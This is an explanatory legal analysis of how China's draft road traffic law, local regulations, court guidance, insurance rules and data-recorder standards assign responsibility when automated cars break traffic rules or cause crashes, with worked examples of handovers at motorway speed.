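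If the measures copied the ordinary fine, its effect would depend on the size of the fleet and how likely violations are to be detected. Suppose a software fault makes every car illegally cross a solid line once a week, and each violation costs 200 yuan. If the police caught every violation, Changan's 46 pilot cars would incur about 480,000 yuan in fines a year, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would incur about 1.04 billion yuan. If cameras caught one violation in a hundred, the larger fleet's fines would fall to about 10 million yuan, which a large carmaker might find cheaper than fixing the fault.

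The police could catch more violations by using the cars' own data. Article 100 seems broad enough to allow this, but it doesn't specify whether manufacturers must report violations that no camera recorded.

Licence points are another gap. Under Article 32, a driver who collects too many points has to hand in their licence, take a course and pass a new test before getting it back. Points identify repeat offenders, even if each fine is small. They attach to drivers, so a violation by an automated system would give points to nobody unless the measures created a substitute.

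The closest substitute would be a count of violations for each software version, but neither the draft nor the pilot's rules seem to provide for one. The count would have to account for distance, because a version that drives 100 million km will commit more violations than an equally lawful one that drives 1 million km.

The way the police group violations also affects whether the company gets a hearing. Article 111 gives a company the right to one before a fine of 10,000 yuan or more. Fifty separate 200-yuan fines would not qualify, but a single 10,000-yuan fine for the underlying fault would. Treating the fault as one case would give the company a fair chance to contest the technical evidence and would spare the police from arguing about the same software fifty times.

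### Suspending or recalling a system

Under Article 101, if the police ministry's risk assessment found that a system endangered road safety, the relevant authorities would order the manufacturer or importer to suspend or stop its use. They would also order a recall, repairs, replacements, refunds or compensation in accordance with the law.

The authorities can use this power without a previous violation or crash. If an assessment found that a system misread temporary speed limits, they could act before anyone was hurt. The power also applies to every car that uses the system, whereas a ticket covers a single violation.

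A suspension stops people from using the automated function, perhaps while engineers look for the cause of a defect, whereas a recall corrects the defect, which the maker can sometimes do with a software update. During a suspension, the owner of a Level 3 car could still drive it by hand under the ordinary rules in Article 95, but a Level 4 shuttle without a steering wheel could not be used until the suspension ended.

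Under the draft, the authorities can use this power if a system poses a "road traffic safety risk", with no qualifier such as "serious" or "unreasonable". Every system that drives on public roads poses some risk, so officials will have to decide how much risk justifies a suspension. The article also has no deadline for ending a suspension and no requirement to publish an assessment. A maker might therefore struggle to find out what it has to fix, and a buyer might not learn why a function they paid for has stopped working.

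Article 157 gives the product authorities a narrower power to require the maker to suspend a version of the system if a testing institution gives false results for its traffic rules test. The authorities wouldn't have to show that the version was dangerous, because the evidence that it obeyed traffic rules would no longer be reliable.

### The case for making manufacturers answer

Zheng Fei told Yicai that control passes from the driver to the system at Level 3 and above, so penalising the driver would be unfair and unreasonable. Zheng Zhifeng agrees and told Liu that the draft suits the technology and should reassure buyers about using it.

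This is a good reason to stop penalising the person in the seat, but penalising the manufacturer needs a separate reason, because it isn't steering at that moment either. The reason is that the manufacturer decided in advance how the system would respond to a red light or a solid line, and the person using the car usually can't change that.

Owners also have some control, because they maintain the car. Article 26 requires them to keep it in good condition and to keep it off the road until they have fixed any safety hazard. Suppose an owner ignores a brake warning for three months, and the car then crosses a stop line while driving itself. The maker can fairly argue that it could not make the owner have the brakes checked.

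But the maker could have stopped the automated function from switching on while the warning was active, since Article 96 requires it to enforce operating conditions that include the state of the vehicle. The owner's neglect is a stronger defence for the maker when the car couldn't detect the problem. Even then, Article 97 excuses the maker only if the violation was unrelated to the function, and it doesn't give the maker a right to recover a fine from the owner. The later measures could deal with this by allowing a penalty for the owner's own breach.

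**Ability to fix the fault.** A manufacturer can find the error behind a violation and send a correction to every car, while a ticketed driver can change only their own driving. Zhang Li told Yicai that "handling" a violation should mean more than punishment, because the main aim is to get companies to improve their products and avoid new risks. Zheng Fei expects that holding companies responsible will encourage safer algorithms and better ways of tracing what a system did.

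Article 97 names only the manufacturer and the importer, so the ticket may not go to the company best able to fix the fault. If a supplier delivers the driving system as a sealed product, the carmaker may be unable to inspect or repair the code. A robotaxi company may also write the software and run the service with cars that another firm built.

It still makes sense to begin with the manufacturer, because it chose the supplier, applied for product access and can write a duty to fix faults into the supplier's contract. It also means the police don't have to work out which of several companies caused each illegal lane change. This approach works less well when a small carmaker depends on a powerful supplier, and it fails if the manufacturer has gone out of business. The draft doesn't name anyone to take over in that case.

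**Deterrence.** If violations cost the maker money or put its system at risk of suspension, it has a reason to prevent them. But a user who pays nothing may become careless. For example, a user might keep watching a film when a Level 3 car nears the end of its permitted stretch of motorway and signals them to take over. The system would then perform its minimal-risk manoeuvre, and if it couldn't reach the hard shoulder, it would stop illegally in a traffic lane.

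The maker would probably have to answer for that stop because the automated function was still driving, but the user could have prevented it by taking the wheel. A larger fine for the maker wouldn't give the user any reason to respond next time.

The maker can influence such users by making the warnings harder to ignore, asking them to take over earlier, or locking the function after they repeatedly fail to respond. But it can't make them drive, and the draft's chapter on automated cars doesn't require them to respond to a takeover request. Zhang Li considers the lack of duties for users a weakness. He is particularly concerned about people who use a car after someone has cracked, altered or deceived its automated system.

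The draft partly addresses his concern. Article 157 penalises anyone who alters an automated function without permission. They must restore the function, and if that is impossible, the police can have the car scrapped. They also face a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan or, if they made 10,000 yuan or more illegally, two to ten times that gain. But the article doesn't clearly cover someone who knowingly uses a car that another person altered, or who fools the driver monitor without changing the function.

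The best reason to hold the manufacturer responsible is that it can fix faults, which is true even when the owner or user contributed to the violation. It is harder to judge whether the rule will deter anyone until the measures set the penalties. A sensible version would hold the manufacturer responsible first and add a smaller, separate penalty for users who ignore a takeover request without good reason.

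### Criminal responsibility

Article 133 of China's Criminal Law makes it an offence to cause an accident by breaking traffic rules if the accident kills or seriously injures someone or causes heavy property damage. Drunk driving is a separate offence, and courts have applied it to people who left the driving to a Level 2 system. Both offences are much easier to apply to a human driver than to a company. Under Chinese law, a company can commit a crime only where the law provides for it, and Article 133 does not.

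Suppose a Level 3 car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its user is lawfully looking away. It would be hard to show that the user broke a traffic rule. Prosecutors might consider the offence of making or selling products that fail safety standards, which companies can commit, but the car may have met every standard and still made a fatal mistake. Prosecutors could also investigate individual engineers or managers, but dozens of people may have been involved in a software decision, none of whom knew that it could cause this crash.

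The draft traffic law doesn't settle who, if anyone, should face prosecution. Its general provisions on fatal accidents and substandard vehicles refer cases to the criminal law, and Article 157 does the same for illegal alterations and false test results. The chapter on automated cars has no criminal provision. Article 97 doesn't settle the question either, because having to answer to the police for a violation is different from having committed a crime.

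Zheng Fei wants supporting rules to divide criminal responsibility more precisely. A clear duty for users would partly help, because a court could then ask whether someone had ignored a takeover request. For companies, the rules could define the conduct that deserves prosecution, such as hiding a known fault from the ministry. Without such a rule, nobody may be criminally responsible for some fatal crashes. That isn't necessarily unjust if nobody was seriously at fault, and the authorities could still suspend the system under Article 101.

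### The bill's progress

Justice Minister He Rong presented the draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 25 August 2026 on behalf of the State Council. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), it is the first comprehensive revision of a law enacted in 2003. Government agencies had sought comments on earlier versions in 2015 and 2021. The 2021 version added one provision on testing and eventually selling and using automated vehicles, while the current draft has a chapter of nine articles.

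The legislature published the text of the bill on 28 August and took comments until 26 September. The bill does not appear to have had a second reading by early December. It was not on the proposed agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 2 to 6 November (法治日报, *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行*, 2026) or among the bills that Xinhua listed when the session opened.

The delay doesn't necessarily mean the bill is in trouble. A bill on state assets waited from the committee's 19th session to its 25th for a second reading, according to Xinhua's preview of the November session. But the traffic bill has already fallen behind a bill on cross-border corruption, which had its first reading at the same August session and its second in November.

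NPC Observer expects the traffic bill to pass after three reviews, which would leave two to come. The draft leaves the date it takes effect blank. The police ministry could use the time between passage and that date to write the measures under Article 103. Without them, officers would know which company to contact but not what penalty to impose.

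## Who pays for injury and damage

Civil law governs compensation for the person the car hit, and any fine under Article 97 of the draft traffic law is separate.

Suppose a privately owned Level 3 car, approved for city streets, turns right and hits a cyclist while the system is driving. The owner is in the driver's seat, lawfully reading messages. The cyclist's medical bills, lost income and other losses come to 1 million yuan.

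### The cyclist's claim

The hospital has to treat the cyclist without waiting for payment. Under Article 90 of the draft, the car's compulsory insurer pays for emergency treatment up to the policy limit. If the costs exceed that limit, or if the car is uninsured or leaves the scene, a public relief fund advances some or all of the money and recovers it from whoever was responsible.

Article 91 covers the cyclist's total loss. The compulsory insurer pays first, and whatever remains falls on the "motor vehicle side", a term for whoever is answerable for the car. If the insurer pays 200,000 yuan, the remaining 800,000 depends on who was at fault:

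| Finding | Compulsory insurer | Motor vehicle side | Left with the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car's side at fault, cyclist not | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Both at fault, court reduces the claim by 30% | 200,000 | 560,000 | 240,000 |
| Cyclist at fault, car's side not | 200,000 | At most 80,000 | At least 720,000 |

The 10% cap in the last row applies to the shortfall after insurance, so it is 80,000 yuan, not 100,000. For simplicity, the table uses the same insurance payment throughout, although current limits are much lower when the insured side bears no responsibility. If the cyclist rode into the car on purpose, the car's side owes nothing.

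A different rule would apply to a collision with another car. Each side pays in proportion to its fault, so a driver hit by a Level 3 car would have to show that the other side was at fault to get more than the insurance pays.

The draft doesn't define "the motor vehicle side". Under the Civil Code, the user of a borrowed or rented car pays, and the owner pays only if also at fault. In this example, the owner is the user. If the owner has 500,000 yuan of commercial third-party cover, that insurer pays next, and the owner owes the remaining 300,000 yuan.

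### The claim against the maker

The owner may feel that someone else should pay. Under the Civil Code, a producer must pay for harm that a defect in its product causes, even if the producer was not careless. The victim can claim from the producer or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect.

Article 93 of the draft would repeat this for traffic. It covers defects in vehicles, parts, helmets and child seats, including defects that made an injury worse. But it makes manufacturers and sellers liable "in accordance with the law", so it adds no new test for a defect.

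The cyclist could therefore sue the maker for the 800,000 yuan instead of the owner. But a claim against the owner and the insurer is much easier, because the cyclist doesn't need an expert to explain the software. The owner would then have to recover 300,000 yuan from the maker, and the commercial insurer could probably sue the maker in the owner's place for the 500,000 it paid. A large insurer can afford that lawsuit, but an owner might spend much of the 300,000 on it.

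The draft doesn't settle whether the compulsory insurer could recover its 200,000 yuan from the maker too. If it can't, everyone who buys compulsory insurance will pay part of the cost of defective driving systems.

An owner injured in the same crash is in a weaker position than the cyclist. Compulsory insurance covers only people outside the insured car, so the owner would have to prove a defect or rely on separate accident cover.

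### What Shenzhen and Beijing decided

Some cities made rules on who pays for injury and damage before the national legislature did. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2025) argues that national legislation was premature and that local experiments could provide the experience needed to write it. Baidu and Huawei, which have a commercial interest in the rules, funded some of the research.

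Shenzhen has special legislative powers as a special economic zone. Its regulation, in force since August 2022, appears in official English as 深圳市司法局's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024). Article 53 has two rules for crashes in which the automated car bears responsibility:

- If the car has a driver, the driver pays.
- If a "fully automatic" car has no driver, its owner and manager pay.

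Under Article 54, whoever has paid can claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the damage. The article doesn't take away the victim's right to sue the manufacturer.

In Shenzhen, then, the person reading messages would owe the cyclist the 800,000 yuan, less any commercial insurance, even if the car belonged to a friend. Article 35 requires the driver to monitor the car and its surroundings in automated mode, so a person reading messages has already breached a duty. The result would seem harsh if Level 3 users were allowed to look away.

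Shenzhen requires a driver in Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Only fully automatic cars, which can handle all kinds of road, may go without one. Article 53 covers cars with a driver and fully automatic cars without one, so a driverless Level 4 robotaxi fits neither category. Separate testing rules apply during trials, so this gap would matter only once such a car had an ordinary registration. Yu and colleagues write that Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district both make the "owner or manager" responsible, but Shenzhen's text does so only for fully automatic cars.

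Beijing's municipal regulation on autonomous vehicles, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), took effect on 1 April 2025. None of its 48 articles determines who compensates a victim, which leaves the question to national law. Under Article 31, the police investigate and handle crashes according to national rules, though the parties may settle minor property damage themselves. Article 32 requires companies to give the police evidence and, if asked, an analysis of the accident. Article 35 makes manufacturers responsible for product quality and consistent production, which could support a defect claim but doesn't create a new kind of claim.

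MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025) describes this as a step back from local efforts to determine liability. Yu and colleagues explain that Beijing lacks the power Shenzhen and Pudong have to depart from national law, so it had little choice. In Beijing, the calculation in the table applies to the cyclist, with the existing Article 76 in place of draft Article 91.

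### Article 11 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion setting out its first rules for disputes involving AI. The opinion has 24 articles, according to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), and Article 11 deals with crashes. The opinion guides judges in applying existing law and doesn't create a new kind of liability.

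Under Article 11, the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law govern compensation for crashes involving cars with automated or assisted driving. If a product defect caused the crash, courts should also uphold claims against the producer or seller.

Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) reports on a commentary by the court's research office that explains how judges assign liability. Judges first use the ordinary traffic rules to decide how much responsibility each party to the crash bears. They then use product liability or general tort law to decide who within each party should finally bear the cost. According to the commentary, this approach applies until legislators write special rules for automated cars.

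The article adds a rule for assisted driving, which accounts for most current cases, according to CCTV News's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). If a driver's fault and a defect in the car combine to cause the same harm, the victim can claim from the driver and the maker or seller together. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, they split the compensation according to their responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine each share.

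Suppose the car that hit the cyclist was at Level 2, its automatic braking was defective, and its driver was looking at a phone. If the court puts 60% of the liability on the driver and 40% on the maker, the driver owes 480,000 yuan of the remaining 800,000 and the maker owes 320,000. The court's commentary stresses that adding the maker as a defendant helps when the driver can't pay and the insurance falls short, but it helps only partly, because each defendant owes just its own share. If the driver has 100,000 yuan, the cyclist collects 420,000 and is still 380,000 short.

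Article 11 also gives buyers a remedy if a maker or seller misdescribes a car's automation level, intelligence, performance or purpose, even if there has been no crash. A buyer who paid for "automated driving" and received Level 2 can sue under the Civil Code and consumer law, which allows extra damages of up to three times the price for fraud. The injured cyclist cannot use this remedy because they did not buy the car, and would have to argue that the misleading name helped cause the crash by encouraging the driver to look away.

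A person using a Level 2 system is still the driver, no matter when the system switches off. The opinion makes it clear that the maker may have to pay as well, but someone still has to prove that the car was defective. 每经网's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that the opinion may end the practice in which an assistance system switches off a second before impact and leaves the driver with the blame.

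### What fault means when nobody was driving

To use the table, a court must be able to tell whether the car's side was at fault. When a person is driving, the court asks whether they drove carelessly. In the Level 3 example, the owner did nothing careless, and the system can't be careless in the ordinary sense.

One answer is to consider only human fault. The owner would be at fault for ignoring a brake warning, altering the software or failing to respond to a takeover request, but not for the system's mistakes. The car's side would then not be at fault in the example and might owe the cyclist at most 80,000 yuan. The cyclist would have to prove a defect to recover the other 720,000 yuan from the maker.

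Even then, Article 91 is ambiguous. It makes the car's side pay when the cyclist is blameless and caps the payment when the car's side is blameless, but it doesn't specify which rule prevails when neither side is at fault. The first rule probably fits better, because the cap follows a clause about cyclists who were at fault. The conflict matters less with human drivers, since somebody has usually made a mistake. But if courts looked only for human carelessness, it could arise in almost every crash that a driving system caused.

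The alternative is to judge how the car drove. If it turned across a cyclist who had right of way, the car's side was at fault, whether a person or the system was steering. The police already do something close to this. Under Article 88 of the draft, their accident report records the causes of the crash and each party's responsibility, and an officer can establish from video that a car failed to give way.

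Judging the car's driving is the better approach. It fits the phrase "motor vehicle side", which means a side rather than a person, and it follows the order in the court's commentary, where the cause within each side is considered second. It also protects the driver of another car, who would otherwise be unable to show that anyone was at fault. The drawback is that an innocent owner may have to pay first, which is tolerable only if insurance covers most of the payment.

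The court did not decide what share of liability a Level 3 user bears. Article 11 has no rule for automated-driving cases that involve both human fault and a vehicle defect. Zhang Li, the law scholar, told Yicai that this is probably because an automated car has no driver, and liability for a crash is closely tied to driving. He added that people in the car might still be responsible for supervising it, and that courts have almost no cases on which to base a rule.

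Suppose the system asks the owner to take over, but the owner keeps reading and the car brakes too late to avoid the cyclist. The opinion mentions Article 1172 only for assisted driving, but the article is a general rule, so a court could still use it to divide liability between the owner and the maker. A user who does take over may also have a defence. If the system creates a sudden danger and the user swerves into someone else, the Civil Code generally holds whoever caused the danger liable, unless the user's reaction was improper or excessive.

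### Proving a defect in learned software

A claim against the maker depends on whether the product is defective. Chinese courts decide this by asking whether it poses an "unreasonable danger" (Dai, Li and Yuan, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). In a case before the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court, a buyer complained that an automatic emergency braking system couldn't detect certain targets in some situations. The manual had clearly warned of this, and the court held that the system was not defective.

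The same defence should fail if a maker of Level 3 cars tries it by listing everything its system can miss. A warning makes a braking aid safer because the driver can watch for whatever the aid misses, but a Level 3 user is allowed to look away. If the system can't reliably detect cyclists at dusk, the maker should stop it from operating at dusk, because the cyclists won't have read a warning in the car's manual.

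Another difficulty is that defects in learned software can be hard to identify. If a brake hose bursts, an engineer can point to the broken hose. But when a neural network fails to recognise a cyclist, there may be no broken part or wrong line of code, only millions of numbers that gave a bad result on that occasion. Yu and colleagues list self-learning and opaque algorithms among the features that complicate findings of defect. In an industry study supported by Changan, 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) count poor explainability among the obstacles to wider commercial use.

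The cyclist doesn't have to explain the network, however. There are several ways to show that its behaviour was unreasonably dangerous:

- The model fails a mandatory national standard, such as the requirement to drive at least as safely as an attentive human.
- Other cars with the same software have made the same mistake.
- The maker later corrected the behaviour with an update or a recall.
- An expert replays the recorded scene and the system fails again.

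Replay could be the most useful of these. The expert can rerun the same software on the car's sensor data, slightly varying the light, speed and angle. If the system hits the cyclist in 400 of 1,000 versions, it has a systematic weakness. If it hits the cyclist in only one, the maker will call the crash a freak event and argue that no driver, human or automated, is perfect.

The court would then have to decide whether to judge the system as a whole or only how it drove in this crash. A system that rarely fails may be reasonably safe overall and still hit a cyclist whom any attentive driver would have seen. If the court judged the whole system, the cyclist would have no claim against the maker for the rare errors that testing doesn't find. If it judged only the crash, the maker would have to pay for nearly every avoidable crash, which comes close to strict liability for bad driving.

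Makers also have defences under the Product Quality Law. They are not liable if the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation, or if the science of the time couldn't have revealed it. Both defences suit a part that stays the same after sale, such as a brake hose, better than software that the maker changes every month. Courts should probably treat each update as a new release. Otherwise, a maker could introduce a fault after the sale and argue that it isn't liable because the original car was sound.

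Ji Xuehong told 每经网 that the better-informed side should carry more of the burden of proof. The maker could use vehicle data to show that the user took over too late or used the system outside its limits. This seems right for Level 3. The court's opinion already lets judges order companies to produce driving data, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof. If the data are complete and still don't explain the crash, the cyclist's claim against the maker fails.

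### Insurance

Article 99 of the draft would extend compulsory insurance to automated cars and leave the details to the State Council. It would also encourage, but not require, manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial insurance.

The existing insurance scheme assumes that the buyer influences the risk. Under Article 22, owners and managers must buy the policy, and premiums vary with the car's violations and crashes. If the system runs a red light, the maker answers to the police under Article 97, but the owner's premium could still rise. The State Council could avoid this by setting a separate part of the premium for automated driving and charging it to the maker, which would also give the maker a reason to reduce crashes.

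Local rules already require more than the national minimum. An owner registering an automated car in Shenzhen needs compulsory insurance, third-party liability insurance and, if the car carries people, cover for passengers. For tests, demonstrations and road pilots, Beijing requires compulsory insurance, carrier's liability insurance and supplementary commercial cover. Beijing's list of activities doesn't mention ordinary private use.

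Insurance designed for private Level 3 owners has had little chance to develop, because private buyers can't yet take part in the national pilot. In March 2025, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, proposed to the government a dedicated insurance scheme for automated driving, according to the trade magazine 智能网联汽车 (2025).

Carmakers have made narrower promises. In July 2025, BYD said it would cover losses caused by its automated parking function in China. This can spare an owner a dispute over a dented door, but parking happens at walking pace and the sums are small. The promise also depends on the company's terms and solvency, whereas a cyclist can claim on compulsory insurance regardless of what the carmaker promised its customer.

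### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, the person or company named by law must pay for harm even if nobody proves they were at fault. China already comes close to this when a car hits a cyclist who did nothing wrong, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The dispute is over crashes in which nobody can prove a defect, and over collisions between cars.

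The argument for making the maker strictly liable is that victims shouldn't have to bear losses caused by software that even its designers can't fully explain. The maker can also spread the cost across all its cars. If 100,000 cars cause 20 crashes a year like the one in the example, at 800,000 yuan each, the maker would pay 16 million yuan a year, or 160 yuan per car. And because it would pay even for errors that a court wouldn't call defects, it would have a reason to keep improving a system that already met the standard.

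One argument for keeping fault as a condition of liability is that no system could prevent some crashes. Suppose a child runs out four metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, too close to avoid a collision even with an instant reaction. Requiring the manufacturer to pay for that crash wouldn't make future cars safer, but it would raise the price of automated driving, perhaps enough to keep some people driving themselves when the system would have been safer.

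A maker that paid for every crash in automated mode would also have an incentive to hand control back whenever the road became difficult. Legislators could counter this by keeping the maker liable for some seconds after a takeover request, but they would have to choose how many and decide who pays when a user takes over at once and drives badly.

The court has not chosen between these positions. The court newspaper's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the court's drafters thought different uses of AI should stay under the different liability principles the Civil Code sets for them. It also reports a view from the court's judicial committee that judges should push developers to take more responsibility for safety.

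The arguments for requiring fault are much better reasons to protect makers from liability than to leave victims unpaid. The child's family needs the money whether or not the car could have stopped. It would be sensible for compulsory insurance to pay people outside the car regardless of fault, up to a much higher limit than the 200,000 yuan in the example. The insurer could then recover the money from the maker unless the maker proved that the system had driven at least as well as an attentive human. The State Council could raise the insurance limit in its measures under Article 99, but putting the burden of proof on the maker would probably require a change in the law.

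## What cars must record, and what the record shows about a handover

To recover money from a carmaker, an insurer has to show how the car drove just before the crash, and a carmaker that blames the user has to show when the user took over. The user may remember little if they were lawfully reading messages when the trouble began. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that in a car without a human driver, the automated system's data could be the only direct record of a collision.

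China's standard for driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, is meant to supply this evidence. The recorders log when the automated system was active and what it did. According to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*, the aim is to help investigators reconstruct crashes and decide who was liable.

### What the recorder keeps

The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) covers recorders in passenger and goods vehicles. It took effect on 1 January 2026 for new models applying for approval. The industry ministry had approved the Changan and BAIC models two weeks earlier, so the standard did not yet apply to them.

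The standard sets out how a recorder must work but does not require cars to have one. The drafters left that requirement to a separate standard on automated systems, according to 汽标委智能网联汽车分标委's *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. The recorder standard does not cover Level 2 cars, which will have their own recording requirements from January 2027 under GB 47955-2026, as AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports.

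Cars and light vans may have either an event-triggered recorder (Type I) or a continuous one (Type II). Buses and heavier lorries must have the continuous type, because the drafters could not find a crash trigger that suited all commercial vehicles.

The consultation draft of 2022 gives detailed figures, some of which may have changed in the final version. Under this recorder draft, both types log the date, time and position whenever one of these things happens:

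- the automated system switches on or off
- the system sends a takeover request
- the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre
- the system or the car suffers a severe failure
- the driver operates the control that switches the system on or off
- the car is at risk of a collision

An event-triggered recorder must log collisions in the same way, while a continuous one needs no separate entry for them. The event-triggered type also makes a fuller record of collisions and near misses. An event counts as a near miss if the system demands braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, a trigger that the final standard keeps. This fuller record runs from 15 seconds before the event to 5 seconds after it, but the maker may end it earlier if the system switches off. The drafters had considered starting it 5, 10 or 18 seconds before the event.

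The fuller record samples different data at different rates. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 22 metres a second, so the gaps between samples can be long:

| Data | Minimum samples per second | Distance between samples at 80 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration | 50 | 0.4 m |
| Speed; type, position and speed of nearby objects | 10 | 2.2 m |
| The system's steering and speed commands; outside images | 4 | 5.6 m |
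| User's seat belt, presence in the seat and fitness to take over; pedals and steering wheel | 2 | 11 m |

The recorder samples the human's actions least often, although disputes about a handover depend heavily on them.

An event-triggered recorder must hold at least five fuller records, and a continuous one at least eight hours of driving. Each must also hold 2,500 short time-and-place entries. When the memory is full, new data generally replace the oldest, but a near-miss record can't overwrite a collision record, and nothing can overwrite a collision record that the recorder has locked. If locked records fill the memory, the recorder may erase them once the maker has stored them securely on its own servers.

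The data must be stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. If a crash cuts the recorder's power, it still has to save everything up to the start of the event, which in practice requires a backup power source such as a capacitor. It may lose the seconds after the impact. Crash tests check only whether data already in the memory survive, because the automated system can't drive the car during the test.

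The drafters proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet the rules on images, power loss and data reading. If the final standard keeps that timetable, these rules will apply to new models from January 2028.

### The crash recorder and live data

Many cars also have an event data recorder, which GB 44497-2024 does not replace. It captures a few seconds around a collision, whether a human or the system was driving. The standard for these recorders, GB 39732-2020, *Vehicle event data recorder system*, took effect in 2022 and applies mainly to passenger cars that have one. GB 44497-2024's drafters expected investigators to use the event data recorder for crashes in manual mode.

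*Data Compliance Assessment of Vehicle Event Data Recorder* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared crash recorders from several makers against the 2020 standard. The compulsory data were mostly complete but had gaps in special conditions. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) argues that existing standards for crash recorders lack the detailed design requirements that automated cars need.

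Live data are separate from both recorders. 段 and colleagues explain that the 2023 pilot requires the company running the cars to monitor them in real time. Test cars in cities such as Shanghai also send data to a government platform. A remote copy survives if the car burns, but it may have a gap if the connection drops. The recorder in the car works without a connection, but someone has to recover it from the wreck.

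### A handover at 80 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 80 km/h near the end of its permitted stretch of motorway and signals the user to take over. A lorry is stopped in the lane 140 metres ahead, and the system hasn't recognised it.

| Time after the request | Distance covered | What happens | What an event-triggered recorder must keep under the recorder draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
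| 0 s | 0 m | The system sends a takeover request | Time and place of the request |
| 3 s | 67 m | The user puts a hand on the wheel, but the system keeps driving | Nothing |
| 5 s | 111 m | The user brakes hard and the system releases control | Time and place of the release |
| 6.8 s | 140 m | The car hits the lorry at 34 km/h | Nothing, because the system is already off |

The entry for the release determines who was driving at each point. The system drove for the first five seconds and the user for the last 1.8. The hand on the wheel would be useful evidence that the user was responding, but it doesn't change who was driving, because the system was still steering.

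The entry for the request matters more for deciding who was to blame. When the user took control, the lorry was 29 metres away, too close to avoid by braking alone, because a car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 80 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop. But the user took control five seconds after the request, which is at the quick end of the time that Luo and Dong say a relaxed person needs to regain full control. If the system had recognised the lorry when it sent the request, it could have stopped the car with more than 100 metres to spare.

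The recorder draft requires the fuller record for a collision only if the system is active at impact, and for a near miss only if the system itself commands hard braking. In this example, the user braked and the system switched off before the impact, so an event-triggered recorder could comply with the draft and still have no data on the lorry, the pedals or the steering wheel. A continuous recorder would have that data up to the moment the system released control.

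The crash recorder should cover the last 1.8 seconds. Investigators would have to match its data to the release entry, whose time the draft requires only to the nearest second. At this speed, that leaves up to 22 metres of uncertainty about where the release happened.

### Release one second before impact

Suppose instead that the system sends no request and switches itself off one second before the car reaches the lorry, when 22 metres remain. A user who takes one second to react would touch the brake just as the car hits the lorry.

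The log would have an entry for the release but none for a takeover request or for the driver operating the control. This suggests that the system gave up control by itself, but the driver could also have switched it off by pressing the brake. The two cases would look the same in the log, because braking produces no entry of its own and the draft has no code for the reason for a release.

Pedal data could settle whether the user caused the release. If the user didn't touch the brake until afterward, they didn't cause it. But the minimum record in an event-triggered recorder may contain no pedal data for this crash, so investigators would have to get it from the crash recorder or the maker's own logs.

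Recording times in whole seconds adds to the difficulty. If the log places the release at 10:00:05 and another record places the impact at 10:00:06, the two events could have been almost simultaneous or nearly two seconds apart. At 80 km/h, the car could have travelled up to 44 metres in that time. The drafters chose whole seconds to match a United Nations regulation, but recording fractions of a second would make these disputes much easier to resolve.

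### A foot on the brake

A user can also end automated driving by accident. Suppose the maker designed the system to release control at any touch of the brake, and the user stretches, taps the brake for 0.3 seconds and goes back to reading. Nobody is steering, and the car travels 44 metres in the two seconds before the user notices.

With two samples a second, the recorder has a 40% chance of missing a tap that short. If it misses the tap, the log will look as if the system had switched itself off. A recorded tap shows only that the pedal moved, not what the user intended.

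In April 2020, the drafters noted that a driver's input to the steering wheel may not reflect what the driver wants, and they considered data on the driver's actions important for that reason. An investigator could look at several fields together. For example, braking two seconds after a takeover request, with force on the steering wheel, looks like a takeover, while a brief tap with no request and no hands on the wheel looks accidental.

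A better system would require a longer or firmer input before switching off, or keep steering until it had confirmed that the user was in control. The safety standard for Level 3 systems already requires them to switch off safely and show clearly that they are doing so. A car that gives up control at a light touch without a clear warning might therefore be defective, even though the user caused the release.

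### What the draft traffic law leaves undecided

The draft traffic law has different rules for cars with the automated function on and off, but it doesn't define when the function stops being active. The obvious choice is the moment the system releases control. Under that definition, the user in each of these examples would be the driver at impact, including the user who had one second's notice and the user who didn't know the system was off.

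The draft does not set a minimum time for a handover or define what a person must do to take over. It also sets no period after the release during which the maker remains responsible. If the car crosses a solid line half a second after the release, Article 97 no longer clearly applies to the maker, and the police could treat the violation as the user's.

The release entry is good evidence of who was operating the controls, but courts shouldn't treat it as proof of who caused the crash. A system that fails to react to a lorry for five seconds has contributed to the collision, even if a human is braking at the moment of impact. Existing product liability law lets a court take this into account. Traffic fines are less flexible, and the police ministry's later measures could usefully allow a short period in which a driver who has just taken over isn't penalised for a situation the system created.

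### Who can get the data

The police would have the widest access. Article 87 lets them retrieve electronic data from any vehicle in a crash. Article 98 also lets them retrieve an automated car's data if the car crashes while the function is active. Article 87 would still apply if a company argued that Article 98 excludes a crash one second after the release. Article 100 also requires manufacturers to give the police relevant data for registration, traffic management, violations and crash investigations.

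Police can consult a voluntary guide from the China Road Traffic Safety Association on using this material. It covers investigations of crashes involving Level 3 and higher cars, from the first report to the finding on responsibility. Its drafters included the police ministry's road safety research centre and a Baidu subsidiary whose cars may be among those investigated.

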